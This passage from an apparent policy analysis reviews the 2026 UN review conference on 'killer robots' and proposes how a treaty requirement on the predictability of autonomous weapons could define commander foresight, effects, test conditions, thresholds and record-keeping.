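Türkiye also stated for the record that the "must" paragraphs only reflect each state's existing obligations. On that reading, the ban would add no new duty even if its wording were unchanged. If the ban has been dropped, the rules on distinction and proportionality still apply, but states have lost an agreed statement that using an autonomous weapon is unlawful whenever its user cannot foresee the effects as the law requires.

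### Two more years

The convention's Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026. It gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form, which could include a binding protocol. Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*, citing the Swiss broadcaster RTS, reports that some delegations objected to the word "negotiate" in the mandate, so the conference settled on "develop". Most countries supported a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed one.

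Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The ICRC regretted that the conference had not agreed on a clear mandate to negotiate one. It pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before (Anews). The convention works by consensus, so even a majority that large can't overrule the states that object.

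The experts could put predictability back into the text during the next two years, but they would have to persuade the United States, Israel and Russia. The United States and Israel preferred to delete the paragraph, and both complained that the terms were unclear, so a more exact text might help persuade them. It is unlikely to persuade Russia, which told the preparatory meeting in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and that each state should choose its own forms of human control.

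### What would a workable requirement specify?

A speaker from Nottingham University proposed to the experts that *predictability* should mean "reliably anticipating outputs, behavior, and performance" under foreseeable conditions of use. This definition covers what people should predict and under which conditions, but not who has to predict it or how accurately. It also concerns what the weapon does more than the consequences. For example, the recognition software on the drone that hit an apartment building in Zaporizhzhia might have had perfectly predictable outputs without making the residents any safer.

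A better rule might be that nobody may activate an autonomous weapon unless the person responsible for the attack can foresee the weapon's effects in the expected conditions well enough to judge that every strike it might make would be lawful. This is close to the ICRC's view of what the law already requires. Writing the rule down would make it harder for a state to claim that the law requires less, but each part would need some explanation.

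The rule names the person responsible for the attack because a developer's knowledge doesn't help a commander who never receives it. An army can test whether a commander has this knowledge. For example, it could show her the plans for 40 recorded flights and ask her to list in advance what the munition might attack on each one. If the munition attacked something she hadn't listed on six of the flights, her forecasts failed 15% of the time. The army should then improve her training, narrow the conditions of use, or keep her from launching the munition.

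"Effects" should include crashes on the way to the target and harm to people near it. It should also cover the severity of each mistake, which error rates don't measure. For example, one air defence weapon might make five mistakes in 1,000 engagements, each bringing down an airliner with 200 people on board, while another makes 50 mistakes in 1,000, each destroying an empty buoy. A treaty that limited mistakes to 1% of engagements would permit the first weapon, whose mistakes would kill 1,000 people, and ban the second, whose mistakes would kill nobody.

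The September debate on the testing paragraph also covered the conditions of use. Australia wanted "realistic" simulations. Utrecht and APILS warned that deleting the word "variable" before "environments" would allow tests in a narrow range of conditions unlike those of actual use, and suggested "representative and anticipated" environments instead. Their wording is better than "realistic", since a simulation can be realistic but reproduce conditions different from those in which the weapon will be used. The rule should also require that the commander be able to check the conditions before launch, and that the weapon stop or disarm itself when it can detect that they no longer hold.

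The definition of an autonomous weapon also affects which attacks the rule would cover. Shortly before adoption, the chair recorded an understanding that the group's description of these weapons excludes attacks on a "specific group of targets", such as a particular formation, if the attack's planners chose it themselves. As with the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, a munition could therefore fall outside the rule even if the formation scatters before the munition arrives. A careful drafter would limit this exception to cases where the planners have good grounds to expect that the weapon will find only the chosen targets.

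The hardest requirement to specify is how well the commander must foresee the effects. No single threshold would suit both a ship at sea and a city street, so it seems more practical for a treaty to require each state to set and record a threshold for each weapon and type of use before testing begins, and to keep the test results. Officials could not then quietly lower the threshold after seeing the results, and investigators could compare a bad strike with the records.

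Other states could rarely check a government's claim that its weapons are "sufficiently predictable", because the government would not have to show them its evidence. The December draft only encourages states to exchange information about their legal reviews voluntarily, with allowances for national security and commercial secrets. Türkiye stated before adoption that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share source code or training data.

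Outsiders can't inspect a classifier's error rate, which is a good reason to combine a general rule on predictability with simpler limits on area, duration and types of target. Outsiders may be able to establish that a munition stayed in the air for two hours when the limit was 30 minutes, or that it came down 15 kilometres outside any plausible boundary. A duty to keep logs would help a state's own investigators identify such breaches, and might give a court records to request.

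A predictability rule could also lead commanders to choose more destructive weapons because their effects are easier to predict. Suppose a commander can't foresee an autonomous munition's effects well enough to use it, so she orders an artillery barrage that she knows will destroy half a village. The munition might have killed far fewer people. Russia argues that autonomous weapons can reduce the harm of war, and it could be right in a case like this. The existing rules on precautions and proportionality should prevent the barrage, but the drafters should still state that meeting the predictability rule doesn't make an attack lawful, and that a weapon's failure to meet it doesn't permit a more destructive attack by other means.
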